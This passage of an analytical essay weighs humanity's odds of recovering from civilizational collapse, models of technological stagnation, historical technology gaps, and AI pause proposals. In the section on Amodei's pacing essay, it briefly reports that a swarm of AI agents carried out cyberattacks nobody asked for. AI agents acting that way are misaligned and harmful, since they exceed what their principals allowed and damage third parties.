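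The first column is therefore much too pessimistic to be a best estimate. The other two are also based on upper limits, so the true natural rate may be lower still. But our ancestors' survival is evidence only about the dangers they faced, and survivors of a modern collapse might also face a much hotter climate, engineered diseases or leftover weapons.

Rodriguez's mistake about the average wait makes little difference here. With an average of 14,400 years instead of 10,000, the 58% falls to 49%. It also falls to 49% if industry takes exactly 10,000 years to appear, instead of having a constant chance of appearing each year. At the lowest extinction rate, either change alters the result by less than one percentage point.

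In the 2021 interview with Wiblin and Harris, Rodriguez was more optimistic about the timing than in her draft and guessed that recovery would take a couple of thousand years at the longest. Wiblin thought that the risk of natural extinction over 2,000 years might be a single-digit percentage. An annual risk of 1 in 87,000 would make it 2.3%.

### If recovery might be impossible

As the extinction rate falls, every figure in the table approaches 100%. In this model survivors keep trying until they either succeed or die out, so with enough time they always succeed. To allow for a probability *q* that something rules out recovery altogether, we have to multiply the result by 1 − *q*:

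*P* = (1 − *q*) / (1 + *λT*).

If there is a 10% chance that something makes recovery impossible, a 99.6% chance of recovery falls to about 90%, and lowering the extinction rate can't raise it above 90%. Anyone who puts the chance of recovery at 99.99% has to be at least 99.99% sure that nothing makes it impossible.

Rodriguez isn't that sure. She lists several ways she might be wrong, including resource shortages she doesn't know about, a food trap that survivors never escape, crucial skills that nobody can learn from books or objects, and catastrophes unlike any we know of. In the interview, she told Wiblin and Harris that she tends toward optimism and may be too quick to assume that people will do whatever is technologically possible. Her formula accounts for these doubts only to the extent that they lengthen *T*.

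If some obstacle raised the average wait to a million years, the chance of recovering before extinction would be only 47%, even at the lowest extinction rate in the table. A small chance of an extremely long wait therefore lowers the overall odds almost as much as a small chance that recovery is impossible.

MacAskill gives lower odds of recovery in *What We Owe the Future*, roughly 95% if survivors have coal and 90% if they don't. Natural extinction would account for only a few percentage points over a couple of thousand years, so most of the remaining 5% or 10% must come from something like *q*. A commenter on Rodriguez's draft thinks a global catastrophe would reduce humanity's long-term potential by something like 10%, counting both worse values in the recovered world and the chance of getting stuck.

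Both estimates are easier to believe than 99.99%, though neither comes from a calculation. We have seen industry arise only once, with coal near the surface and in a stable climate, so it's hard to see how anyone could be almost certain that it would arise again under different conditions.

### Estimates from the historical record

In *How long until recovery after collapse?*, Jehn estimates recovery time by adding up how long each stage of development took in the past, starting from hunting and gathering. His estimate doesn't depend on an assumed average wait.

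- From foraging to settled farming takes about 2,000 years, or perhaps 500 if the setback is incomplete. Jehn bases this on the downturns that Riris and colleagues found and on a 2011 review by Melinda Zeder, which suggests that farming in the Near East took about 2,000 years to become established.
- From farming to a complex pre-industrial state takes about 2,500 years, the figure from Wand and Hoyer.
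- From there to a modern industrial economy takes about 500 years. The share of workers in farming began to fall around 1500. Jehn counts about 300 years of slow change after that and 200 of fast change.

The stages add up to about 5,000 years. Jehn gave each stage a range of possible lengths and drew random combinations, which gave totals between 3,400 and 8,500 years. Survivors who kept farming could skip the first stage, leaving about 3,000 years.

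The estimate for the first stage is weak because Riris and colleagues' data measure how long populations stayed unusually small, and most of those populations were farming or foraging both before and after the downturn. The 500 years for the last stage has a different problem, because it's the length of a transition that succeeded. Egypt and China had complex states for thousands of years without industrializing, and Jehn's total doesn't include any such delay. Rodriguez's 10,000 and 90,000 years are attempts to estimate that delay. Jehn's and Rodriguez's final ranges overlap, but they measure different things, so the overlap isn't strong evidence that either is right.

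Jehn acknowledges that his total applies only if conditions are good and each stage succeeds. He thinks survivors would probably return to a pre-industrial level within a few thousand years if the collapse doesn't ruin the environment, but he is quite uncertain whether they would get further. One of his readers argues that they wouldn't. This reader thinks the share of workers in farming fell because fossil fuels replaced their labor, and that a society without those fuels could not repeat the change.

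Modern countries have industrialized much faster. Jehn notes that China cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80% to 25% in 50 years, using technology and knowledge from countries that had already industrialized. He doesn't expect survivors to match that pace, since nobody would be left to sell them machines or train their engineers. But a commenter on Rodriguez's draft thinks countries catching up are a better comparison than a repeat of history, since survivors would know what they were trying to build.

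Another commenter on the draft expects recovery to take about 200 years, even for people who start as hunter-gatherers. In this estimate, the survivors would need at most 100 years to reach something like ancient Athens, with enough spare food for some people to study and build things. With diagrams and old machines to copy, they would need about 100 more to industrialize. The commenter argues that most of the time in real history went into inventing things rather than making them.

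That seems right about the wheelbarrow but too optimistic about steel mills and machine tools, where a written description leaves out much of the skill. Population might also limit the speed of recovery, since 80 million survivors growing by 1% a year would take about 230 years to reach the world's mid-eighteenth-century population. Two hundred years seems possible after a milder collapse that left many skilled people alive and in contact with each other, but much less plausible for scattered hunter-gatherers.

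| Estimate | Starting point | Years to industry |
|---|---|---|
| Commenter on Rodriguez's draft | Hunting and gathering | About 200 |
| Rodriguez, best case | Farming soon regained | 100 to 3,700 |
| Rodriguez, interview | Severe collapse | A couple of thousand at most |
| Jehn | Hunting and gathering | 3,400 to 8,500, to a modern economy |
| Rodriguez, pessimistic case | Farming soon regained | 1,000 to 33,000 |

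Most of these differences have little effect on whether recovery ever happens. Whether recovery is possible at all matters more than whether it takes 1,000 years or 8,000. Even if it took 8,500 years, the top of Jehn's range, humanity would have a 91% chance of avoiding natural extinction until then if the risk were 1 in 87,000 a year, and a 99% chance if it were 1 in 870,000.

### What if civilization keeps collapsing?

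A recovered civilization could collapse again. It would eventually regain nuclear weapons and the ability to engineer diseases, and it might be no better than we are at handling them. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Rodriguez said she worried most about a cycle in which civilizations repeatedly collapse and recover and "burn down the clock" until a natural disaster drives humanity extinct.

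Suppose that survivors of any collapse recover with probability *r*, and that a recovered civilization reaches lasting safety with probability *s*. If it doesn't, it collapses and the survivors have to start again. The chance *E* of eventually reaching safety, counting from just after a collapse, is then

*E* = *r*[*s* + (1 − *s*)*E*],

which rearranges to

*E* = *rs* / (1 − *r*(1 − *s*)).

With a 90% chance of recovery and a 50% chance of then reaching safety, *E* is 0.45/0.55, or 82%. If the chance of reaching safety is only 10% each time, *E* falls to 0.09/0.19, or 47%, because people need more recoveries, even though each one is as likely as before.

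The calculation assumes that later recoveries are as easy as the first, which is unlikely if each civilization uses up more of the accessible coal. The last row of this table shows what happens if the chance of recovery starts at 90% and drops by 20 percentage points after every further collapse.

| Chance of recovery after each collapse | *E* if *s* = 50% | *E* if *s* = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Always 99% | 98% | 91% |
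| Always 90% | 82% | 47% |
| 90%, then 70%, 50%, 30%, 10% and 0% | 65% | 18% |

If each civilization has only a 10% chance of reaching safety, raising the chance of recovery after each collapse from 90% to 99% nearly doubles the chance that one eventually reaches it.

The phrase "burn down the clock" overstates the danger from natural disasters. With *r* at 90% and *s* at 10%, people would recover about five times on average before they either reached safety or failed for good. Five recoveries of 3,000 years each would take 15,000 years. The risk of natural extinction over that period would be about 2% if the annual risk were 1 in 870,000, and 16% if it were 1 in 87,000.

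Resources are the more serious limit. Rodriguez thinks enough remain for one recovery or even a few, but is much less sure about many. She told Wiblin and Harris that a shortage of fossil fuels was the most plausible one that could stop a later recovery, especially by about the tenth collapse. Metals might last longer, since each civilization would leave most of its iron for the next.

The forum writer Arepo has built calculators for this problem. *An improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes* (Arepo, 2023) separates today's "time of perils" from later ones. A time of perils is a period when people have the technology to destroy their civilization but have not yet made it secure. People in a later one might have less fuel and more experience of disaster.

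A later post in the same series, *two tools for rethinking existential risk*, includes an example in which success means spreading to other stars, a much harder goal than recovering industry.

| State of civilization | Chance of eventually spreading to other stars |
|---|---|
| Today | 52% |
| Pre-industrial, after a collapse | 23% |
| Industrial, after a collapse | 27% |
| A later time of perils | 28% |

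In this example, a fall to pre-industrial life is a bit more than half as bad as extinction, since it lowers the chance of success from 52% to 23%, while extinction lowers it to zero. Only a small part of that loss comes from the risk of never recovering industry, because pre-industrial survivors have about an 82% chance (23% divided by 28%) of getting back to a time of perils. Most of the loss comes afterward, because a recovered civilization has only a 28% chance of success, compared with 52% for ours.

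The inputs are one person's guesses, and *Two tools for rethinking existential risk* describes them as an early estimate that readers shouldn't take too seriously. Other people who tried the calculator got very different results. A more detailed version has about 65 settings, and nobody has good evidence for most of them. Even so, the example shows that someone can be fairly confident about recovery and still think a collapse would do enormous long-term damage.

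### A simulation of ten futures

Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulated repeated collapse over 1,000 years. They were studying both Earth's future and the search for life elsewhere, since a civilization that spends much of its time in ruins would be harder to detect. They took ten possible futures from an earlier project, such as Big Brother is Watching and Golden Age, and assigned each one values for its resources, dangers and ability to recover.

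The simulation tracks a civilization's technology, *K*, and its stock of resources, *R*. In every year that the civilization is active, technology grows by a fixed amount *g* and resources shrink by a fixed amount *δ*:

*K*(*t* + 1) = *K*(*t*) + *g*

*R*(*t* + 1) = *R*(*t*) − *δ*

The civilization collapses if its resources run out. Each year, it also has a probability *h* of collapsing from an outside shock, such as a war or a misaligned AI. After a collapse, a fraction *c* of its technology survives and its usable resources drop to zero. Nothing changes for *D* years. Resources then return to a fraction *f* of their original level *R*₀, and growth starts again.

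Blanco and colleagues ran each future 200 times, varying most of the numbers slightly. Seven of the ten futures collapsed in every run. The table shows six of the ten. The first three columns of numbers follow directly from the settings, and the last two come from the simulation.

| Future | Years until resources run out | Dormant years after a collapse | Active years before they run out again | Average number of collapses | Share of time active |
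|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living with the Land | 240 | 100 | 24 | 6.6 | 38% |
| Restoration | 267 | 60 | 53 | 7.5 | 57% |
| Ouroboros | 615 | 70 | 215 | About 2 | 87% |
| Deus Ex Machina | 692 | 70 | 242 | About 1.5 | 91% |
| Transhumanism | 25,000 | 20 | 20,000 | None in about two thirds of runs | 99% |
| Golden Age | Never | None | Not applicable | 0 | 100% |

The simulation's settings largely determine its results. In Living with the Land, the civilization starts with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it lasts 240 years. After each collapse, it is dormant for 100 years and then regains 60 units, enough for 24 more years. Adding up the active years by hand gives 384 out of 1,000, almost exactly the 38% of active time in the simulation. The civilization in Golden Age never collapses because its resources never shrink and its chance of an outside shock is zero.

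Blanco and colleagues chose the recovery settings to fit each story and its kind of government, and write that the values "are not based on empirical observation". They assumed, for example, that a civilization would recover in 40 to 60 years under a centralized government and in 50 to 100 under rule by a small group. Those delays are far shorter than most of Rodriguez and Jehn's estimates, because a civilization in the simulation counts as active again once it has some resources, even if it has lost nearly all its technology.

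In Living with the Land, only a fifth of the technology survives each collapse, and 24 years of growth is far too little to replace the rest. With the standard settings, technology peaks at 2.44 units before the first collapse and never rises above about 0.6 again. After several more collapses, its peaks settle at less than a tenth of the first. The simulation counts this civilization as active 38% of the time, but the civilization never regains its former level of technology.

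The equations also can't produce a permanent failure, because resources always come back after the dormant period, however many times the civilization has collapsed. The simulation therefore can't be used to estimate how likely recovery is.

The model is more useful for comparing ways to avoid repeated collapse. When Blanco and colleagues changed one setting at a time, the rate of resource use and the fraction of resources that returned after a collapse usually made the most difference. The exception was Sword of Damocles, a future with a 1 in 200 chance of an outside shock each year, where reducing that chance helped most. Small changes sometimes had large effects, but only near certain thresholds.

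In the model by Blanco and colleagues, the fraction of technology that survived a collapse had almost no effect on any of the outcomes they measured. This follows from the equations, in which technology never affects how fast people use resources, how well they withstand shocks or how soon they recover. The result is therefore not evidence that saving books and machines hardly matters in the real world. Blanco and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem and suggest that a future version should let better technology open up new resources. A model of recovery would also need to let the loss of technology put resources out of reach, such as the copper and coal that require deep mining.

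## Can a civilization stop advancing without sliding back?

An industrial civilization could probably stop advancing for a few centuries without losing much, but it would struggle to do so for thousands of years. During a halt, the power stations still run and people still know how to run them. But miners keep using up the best deposits, governments keep their nuclear weapons, and each year brings another chance of disaster.

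Some farming societies came close to standing still. Incomes in Song China rose and fell around the same high level, and Tokugawa Japan kept most of its restrictions for two centuries without collapsing. But these societies lived mainly on each year's crops and firewood, and they had no weapon that could kill a large share of humanity.

### MacAskill's unsustainable plateau

MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* that progress could stop without anyone deciding to stop it, because new ideas keep getting harder to find. By one estimate, each doubling of the level of technology takes four times as much research as the one before. A fixed number of researchers who took 10 years to achieve one doubling would need 40 years for the next and 160 for the one after that. Countries have so far made up for this by training more researchers, which can't continue forever if the population stops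 growing. The philosopher Eric Schliesser points out in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* that the argument depends on treating these trends as inevitable.

MacAskill mainly worries that we might stop at a level of technology we can't sustain. If technology had stopped advancing for good in the 1920s, people would eventually have run out of fossil fuels with little to replace them, and society would have collapsed. A halt in the 2020s would be safer in this respect, because people already know how to build nuclear reactors, wind turbines, solar panels and large batteries.

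Minerals would be more of a problem. The world's copper reserves would last a little over 40 years at today's rate of mining, and its phosphate rock reserves around 300. During a halt, people could still look for new deposits, recycle more and pay higher prices, but they couldn't count on better machines to make poorer ore worth mining. More people would have to work in mines to produce the same amount of metal, so living standards would probably decline gradually rather than collapse.

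Medicine would also slip back if discovery stopped, because bacteria evolve resistance to existing drugs. Penicillin reliably cured gonorrhea in the 1940s, but most strains now resist it. Farmers face a similar problem with wheat rust, a fungus that keeps overcoming the defenses of resistant varieties. Breeders could keep producing new varieties by methods they already know, but doctors would eventually need new kinds of antibiotics, which would have to be discovered.

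### How risk adds up during a halt

MacAskill also argues that a halted world would remain exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics. If the yearly chance of disaster stays at *h*, the chance of at least one disaster in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*.

| Hazard rate per year | In 100 years | In 1,000 years | In 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
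| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

A thousand-year halt could therefore be very dangerous or fairly safe, depending on the annual risk, which nobody knows. The economist Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate change made the 0.1% figure well known, but Stern assumed it to weigh future costs against present ones and did not measure it. Ord puts the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe in the next century at about 1 in 1,000, or 0.001% a year. For engineered pandemics he gives 1 in 30, or about 0.03% a year, but much of that risk comes from pathogens that nobody can make yet, so it would be lower if biology had stopped advancing.

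These figures are for existential catastrophes. A collapse that leaves survivors is presumably more likely, so a long halt might well end in a collapse followed by the kind of recovery that Rodriguez and Jehn tried to estimate.

The hazard rate might also change during the halt. Governments could dismantle warheads or stockpile vaccines without inventing anything. If the rate started at 0.1% a year and halved every century, the chance of disaster over all future time would be only about 13%. A halt would also end the risk from new experiments. But if most of today's risk comes from things that already exist, such as nuclear weapons, stopping research would lower the rate only slightly. The rate could rise if more people learned to make dangerous pathogens using methods a few experts already know.

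### Does faster growth lower the total risk?

The case against a halt is stronger if more advanced technology would eventually make the world safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start with a simple model in which the hazard rate *δ* depends only on the level of technology, *A*. The chance that humanity never suffers an existential catastrophe is then

*S* = e^(−*X*), where *X* = ∫ *δ*(*A*) d*t* = ∫ (*δ*(*A*) / *Ȧ*) d*A*.

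*X* is the total risk over time, and *Ȧ* is the speed at which technology advances. The second form of the integral adds up the risk by technology level instead of by year. People face each level's hazard rate for as long as they stay there, so advancing twice as fast halves the risk.

Suppose humanity has to pass through a dangerous stage in which the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% a year, and is safe afterwards. If the stage lasts 200 years, the chance of surviving it is e^(−0.2), or 82%. If humanity advances twice as fast, the chance rises to 90%, and if it advances half as fast, the chance falls to 67%. If technology stops during the stage and never restarts, humanity never leaves it, and a catastrophe is certain eventually.

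If there is no safe stage ahead, a catastrophe is certain eventually at any speed of advance, and a halt could be the better choice. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that stopping at a level with a low hazard rate could let civilization last much longer than continuing to more dangerous levels.

They think safety could arrive because people become willing to pay more for it as they get richer. In a second model, the hazard rate is

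*δ* = *kA*^*α* *x*^*β*

where *x* is the share of possible consumption that people keep instead of giving it up for safety, and *k* is a constant. Take *α* = 1 and *β* = 2, the values in their main example. If technology doubles and people consume everything it makes possible, the hazard rate doubles. If they keep their consumption where it was and spend the rest on safety, *x* halves and the hazard rate falls by half. A rich society gains less from extra consumption and has more to lose in a catastrophe, so at some point it starts paying for safety. The hazard rate then rises at first and falls later, a pattern that economists call a Kuznets curve. It falls fast enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving indefinitely only if extra consumption loses its value quickly enough as people get richer.

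Trammell and Aschenbrenner set today's hazard rate at Stern's 0.1% a year. In their example, the rate peaks about 25 years from now, and humanity has a 65% chance of long-term survival. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. We estimate from the same numbers that if technology stopped now and later carried on as before, the chance of survival would fall from 65% to 64% after a ten-year halt, 59% after a century and 24% after a thousand years. Aschenbrenner warned in an earlier, single-author version of the paper that even short-term stagnation could substantially curtail humanity's future, but a ten-year halt does little harm in this example.

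According to the *Summary* of his paper, Thorstad objected that risk in that earlier version came from consumption, when the most worrying risks probably come from new technology. The 2024 model ties the hazard rate directly to technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this answers his objection. But the model still assumes that a planner strikes the best balance between safety and consumption, and they cite two researchers who argue that real governments are far from doing so. They also show that if dangerous technology speeds up while safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, the chance of survival can fall to zero.

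#### Having dangerous technology or inventing it

In the models so far, risk comes from technology that already exists. If it comes instead from inventing new things, because any experiment might go wrong, stopping for good is the safest choice. Trammell and Aschenbrenner include this kind of risk by making the hazard rate also depend on the speed of technological progress, through the term *Ȧ*^*ζ*. Without a policy response, faster progress is safer if *ζ* is below 1, more dangerous if it is above 1, and makes no difference if it equals 1, because the same experiments happen sooner or later. *ζ* could be above 1 if researchers running many experiments at once were more careless.

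In practice both kinds of risk exist. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude in a revised version of *Existential Risk and Growth* that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and could easily be high. They also write that their results aren't an argument against regulating risky technologies, and that delaying one dangerous technology while encouraging a protective one may be better than speeding up or slowing down everything. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an article from a business publication, goes further than the paper supports when it takes the finding to mean that risk "is outrun" and that companies should speed up in a crisis.

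The evidence on which kind of risk matters more is thin. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the innovation economist Matt Clancy puts the chance that faster science can reduce existential risk at about 50%. He finds only weak evidence that it meaningfully increases the risk of extinction. The models give good reason not to stop forever at a dangerous level of technology, but much less reason to avoid a halt of a few decades, which adds little risk if today's hazard rate is low.

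### Jones's empty planet

A civilization might also stop advancing because it has too few people to keep discovering things. Jones (2022) points out in *The End of Economic Growth?* that most economic models of innovation assume a constant or growing population, although women in rich countries were having about 1.7 children each. A population needs slightly more than two to replace itself.

In Jones's simplest model, total output is

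*Y* = *A*^*σ* *N*

where *A* is the stock of ideas, *N* is the number of people, and *σ* measures how much ideas raise output. Everyone can use the same idea at once, so a larger stock makes each person richer. The stock grows at a rate proportional to the population:

*Ȧ*/*A* = *αN*

With a constant population, ideas and incomes grow forever. If the population instead shrinks at a rate *η*, each year adds a smaller percentage to the stock of ideas, and income per person approaches a ceiling of

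*y** = *y*₀ e^(*g*/*η*)

where *y*₀ is today's income and *g* is its growth rate today. If *g* and *η* are both 1%, people end up about 2.7 times as rich as now and never get any richer, while their numbers dwindle toward zero. Jones calls this the Empty Planet result.

The ceiling is lower if ideas get harder to find. Jones represents this by multiplying the growth rate of ideas by *A*^(−*b*), so that growth slows as the stock gets larger. In the simplest case the ceiling becomes

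*y** = *y*₀(1 + *bg*/*η*)^(1/*b*)

With *b* = 3, which is in line with studies of the decline in research productivity, people end up only about 60% richer than today. Another plausible setting makes them 90% richer.

Jones reports that knowledge would take 85 to 133 years to get halfway to its ceiling if ideas get harder to find, and about 250 years in the simpler model. Those times correspond to a population shrinking by 0.5% a year. At the 1% rate he uses for the income figures, his formulas give about 50 to 75 years if ideas get harder to find, and just under 100 in the simpler model. Either way, most of the remaining progress would come in the next few generations.

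In these equations knowledge stops growing but never shrinks, which is implausible if the population keeps falling. A population of 8 billion that shrank by 1% a year would fall to 2.9 billion after a century, 54 million after 500 years and about 360,000 after a thousand. Jones mentions that the economist Michael Kremer noticed the loss of technology in Tasmania, and that the small population of nearby Flinders Island died out altogether. Kremer thought such losses were "of limited importance when looking at the world as a whole", but they would matter a great deal in a world of 360,000 people. Factories that depend on rare specialists and worldwide sales, such as chip plants, would probably close centuries before the population fell that low, so a halt of this kind would turn into a regression.

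Jones also considers what happens when people choose how many children to have. A government that adopts the best possible policies early enough can return the economy to lasting growth. If it waits too long, even those policies leave the world stuck with a shrinking population.

The blog post *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* mentions two forces that might offset the decline. One is that research could draw on the many talented people who have been left out because they were women or grew up in poor countries. This could help for decades, but not indefinitely, because the supply of such people is limited. The other is AI, which might add to the number of researchers or replace them.

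### Hanson's innovation pause

The economist Robin Hanson expects something similar, and has estimated how much progress remains before it happens. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, he assumes that the rate of innovation is proportional to the size of the world economy, which keeps growing for about 30 years and then shrinks along with the population. Suppose it has been doubling every *D* years and then halves every *H* years. All the output of the endless decline adds up to a finite amount, and an economy that had kept growing would have produced the same amount in

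*T* = *D* log₂(1 + *H*/*D*) years.

If *D* is 23.9 years and *H* is 60 years (about 1.5 children per woman), *T* is 43 years. Adding the first 30 years gives 73 more years' worth of innovation at the familiar pace. The total is 58 if the population halves every 30 years and 92 if it halves every 120 years. Hanson expects no more than a century's worth of innovation before a pause that could last many centuries.

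*Turn the Ship, or Abandon It* predicts that the population will eventually grow again through inward-looking groups that have many children, such as the Amish and Orthodox Jews. Jones mentions the same possibility, noting that ultra-Orthodox Israelis have averaged more than seven children per woman. If the roughly 400,000 Amish kept doubling every 20 years, they would number 8 billion in less than 300 years. Many would leave and land would run short, but even much slower growth could end the decline long before humanity died out.

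But more people wouldn't necessarily bring innovation back. Groups that grow by keeping outside influences away might not want new technology, and they would lose little by refusing it if nobody else was advancing either. *Declining fertility rates* (2023), another blog post, quotes Hanson's worry that a culture of innovation might be hard to restart after a long absence. Nobody in a halted world would be practicing research, though factory workers would still practice their trades every day.

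One of Hanson's readers objects that he has reversed cause and effect. The reader argues that innovation made population growth possible, and that with better support for innovators, a tenth of today's population could innovate more than we do now. History partly supports this, since the world of 1900 was very inventive with only about 1.6 billion people. But if each advance takes more research than the last, the same number of people in 2200 would achieve less.

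Another reader thinks the speed of innovation per calendar year doesn't matter, because if half as many people make half as many discoveries, progress per year of human life stays the same. That is a reasonable way to judge whether people's lives are going well, but it leaves out disasters. An asteroid strike is no less likely in a given year when fewer people are alive, and a smaller population isn't obviously less likely to fight a nuclear war.

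Hanson's forecast also has an exception that may prove decisive. If people develop cheap, human-level AI before the decline has gone too far, machines could replace the missing workers and innovation could continue. He thought that would be hard to achieve in time, but that assumption is much less safe now than when he wrote.

### When people wanted a technology back

People have sometimes set a technology aside and returned to it decades or centuries later. Three well-known cases give some idea of the difficulties this causes.

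Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, and Japanese armies were soon using thousands of them. After the government crushed a rebellion in 1638, Japan was at peace for two centuries and its armies had little use for guns. Gunsmiths still made matchlocks, and farmers used them to scare animals away from crops, so the popular story that Japan gave up the gun is an exaggeration. But Japan missed the improvements made elsewhere in that time, including reliable flintlocks, percussion caps and new kinds of artillery.

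In 1850 the Saga domain in southern Japan built a furnace for casting iron cannon, working from a Dutch manual. Its first attempts failed, but it was producing usable guns within a few years. Japanese buyers imported hundreds of thousands of rifles in the 1860s, and in 1880 the army adopted one of Japanese design. Catching up took about 30 years after a gap of more than 200 years. Nobody has a reliable measure of the total harm from falling behind, but part of it was political. Stronger foreign powers forced Japan to accept unfavorable treaties in the 1850s, and it didn't regain full control of its tariffs until 1911. In a worldwide halt, no foreign power would pull ahead like this, but there would also be no foreign rifles to buy or manuals to copy.

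Astronauts last walked on the Moon in December 1972. The next crew to travel there flew around it without landing on NASA's Artemis II mission in April 2026, more than 53 years later. The Apollo program cost about $260 billion in 2020 dollars. NASA's inspector general estimated in 2021 that the agency would spend $93 billion on its return to the Moon by 2025.

NASA lost the factories, suppliers and workers that built the Saturn V, the rocket that carried the Apollo crews, but it kept the plans, despite a popular story that it lost them. When engineers took apart one of the old engines in about 2013, they found that the original builders had made many small adjustments by hand that weren't in the drawings. Even so, they got part of the engine running again. NASA spent much of the $93 billion on new designs rather than on relearning old ones, because it chose to build a different rocket, partly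 from space shuttle parts. The gap was long mainly because Congress didn't want to keep paying for Moon landings after the United States had won the race.

The American nuclear industry is the closest of the three to a halted civilization, because it never stopped using the technology. Companies kept around 100 reactors running, but between the late 1970s and 2013 they started no new ones that they later finished. The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia then began building two reactors, which they expected to finish by 2017 for about $14 billion. They finished in 2024, at a cost of about $35 billion. The owners of another pair in South Carolina gave up in 2017, after spending $9 billion.

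American companies had lost experienced construction managers, workers used to nuclear standards, and suppliers who could make the parts. The reactor vessels for Vogtle came from South Korea, which had never stopped building reactors. This loss of experience doesn't explain all of the extra cost, because the design was also new and unfinished when work began. Chinese companies building the same design finished years late too, despite plenty of recent experience.

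The Vogtle case suggests how a society could lose abilities while trying only to maintain what it has. Suppose it needs 100 reactors, each of which lasts 60 years. If it replaces them at a steady pace, it builds five every three years, and the builders stay in practice. If it builds them all in a 20-year boom, it then has none to build for 40 years, and most of the people who knew how to build them will have retired before the first one wears out.

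## What does this imply for proposals to pause AI?

Proposals to pause AI would stop or slow the development of the most advanced AI systems. No current proposal would halt technology in general, so the evidence about collapse and recovery bears on these proposals only indirectly. People would keep their hospitals, factories and power stations, and in most versions the AI systems they already use. The bigger worry is that a pause might never end, and that humanity would then lose whatever advanced AI could have made possible.

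### What the proposals would stop

The most detailed plan is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and think superintelligence could permanently disempower humanity and plausibly drive it extinct.

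The treaty would ban training a new AI model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require official approval and monitoring for training runs above 10^22. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10^24, so the ban would cover even some new models no larger than those already released. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. (Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.) People could still run existing models and build specialized systems, such as software for self-driving cars.

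A limit on computation alone would not be enough. Scher and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by about two thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 operations today would need only 10^22 in a little over four years, and nobody would be monitoring runs of that size. The treaty would therefore also ban research that leads toward superintelligence. Its drafters think this is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

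The halt would last "potentially decades", until building superintelligence was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Governments might lift it after years of successful research on AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Other possible conditions include strong controls on misuse and a single project to build superintelligence, under worldwide monitoring. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough.

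The leading AI companies have asked for less. According to CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026), Anthropic said in June 2026 that a real pause would require several major companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could verify. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed something milder than the halt the headline suggests.

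In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12), Amodei (2026) argued that companies should slow down enough for safety work to keep up, because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI and a swarm of AI agents had recently carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. But he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger.

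*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the idea within nine hours. Hassabis added that the details still needed work. Amodei's plan starts with independent evaluators who have desks, badges and laptops inside each company. Altman promised to admit them too, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026). The hardest part would be an international "speed limit" on AI that improves itself.

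These commitments have since become somewhat firmer but remain mostly voluntary. In late September, President Trump and the heads of the largest American AI companies signed voluntary safety standards, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation including speed limits and outside audits. He also wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", so he does not support a pause in the treaty's sense.

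The only proposal for a permanent ban is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, described in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). The bill would stop work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. It would also permanently ban superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for some violations. It defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or one that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The first half of that definition is vague, because AI already exceeds humans in many fields and someone would have to decide how many fields count. The bill has little chance of passing in the current Congress.

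| Proposal | What it would stop | For how long | How it would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | Large training runs and research toward superintelligence, worldwide | Potentially decades | Governments agree that the main dangers are under control |
| Company leaders' slowdown | Nothing completely, but new abilities would arrive later | Perhaps a year or two | Safety work catches up, or foreign competitors do |
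| Sanders–Casar bill, temporary part | Work on the most advanced AI in the United States | Until federal rules exist | The new department issues rules and approves systems |
| Sanders–Casar bill, permanent part | Superintelligence in the United States | Forever | A later Congress repeals it |

### Which evidence about collapse still applies

A pause would threaten few of the abilities that a collapse would destroy. The skills most likely to fade are those of the people who train large models. If a pause lasted decades, many of these people would retire, as American reactor builders did, and resuming training would be slow and expensive. But the code, published research and existing models would survive, and companies would still have engineers who ran those models every day.

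The odds of recovery matter because a collapse could happen during a pause, and the loss would be permanent only if the survivors never rebuilt. Suppose the chance of a global collapse is 0.5% a year, and MacAskill is right that survivors would have a 90 to 95% chance of recovering. Collapse would then add only 0.025 to 0.05% a year to the risk of permanent loss, plus some risk that the recovered world would have worse values. A high chance of recovery therefore makes a pause less risky.

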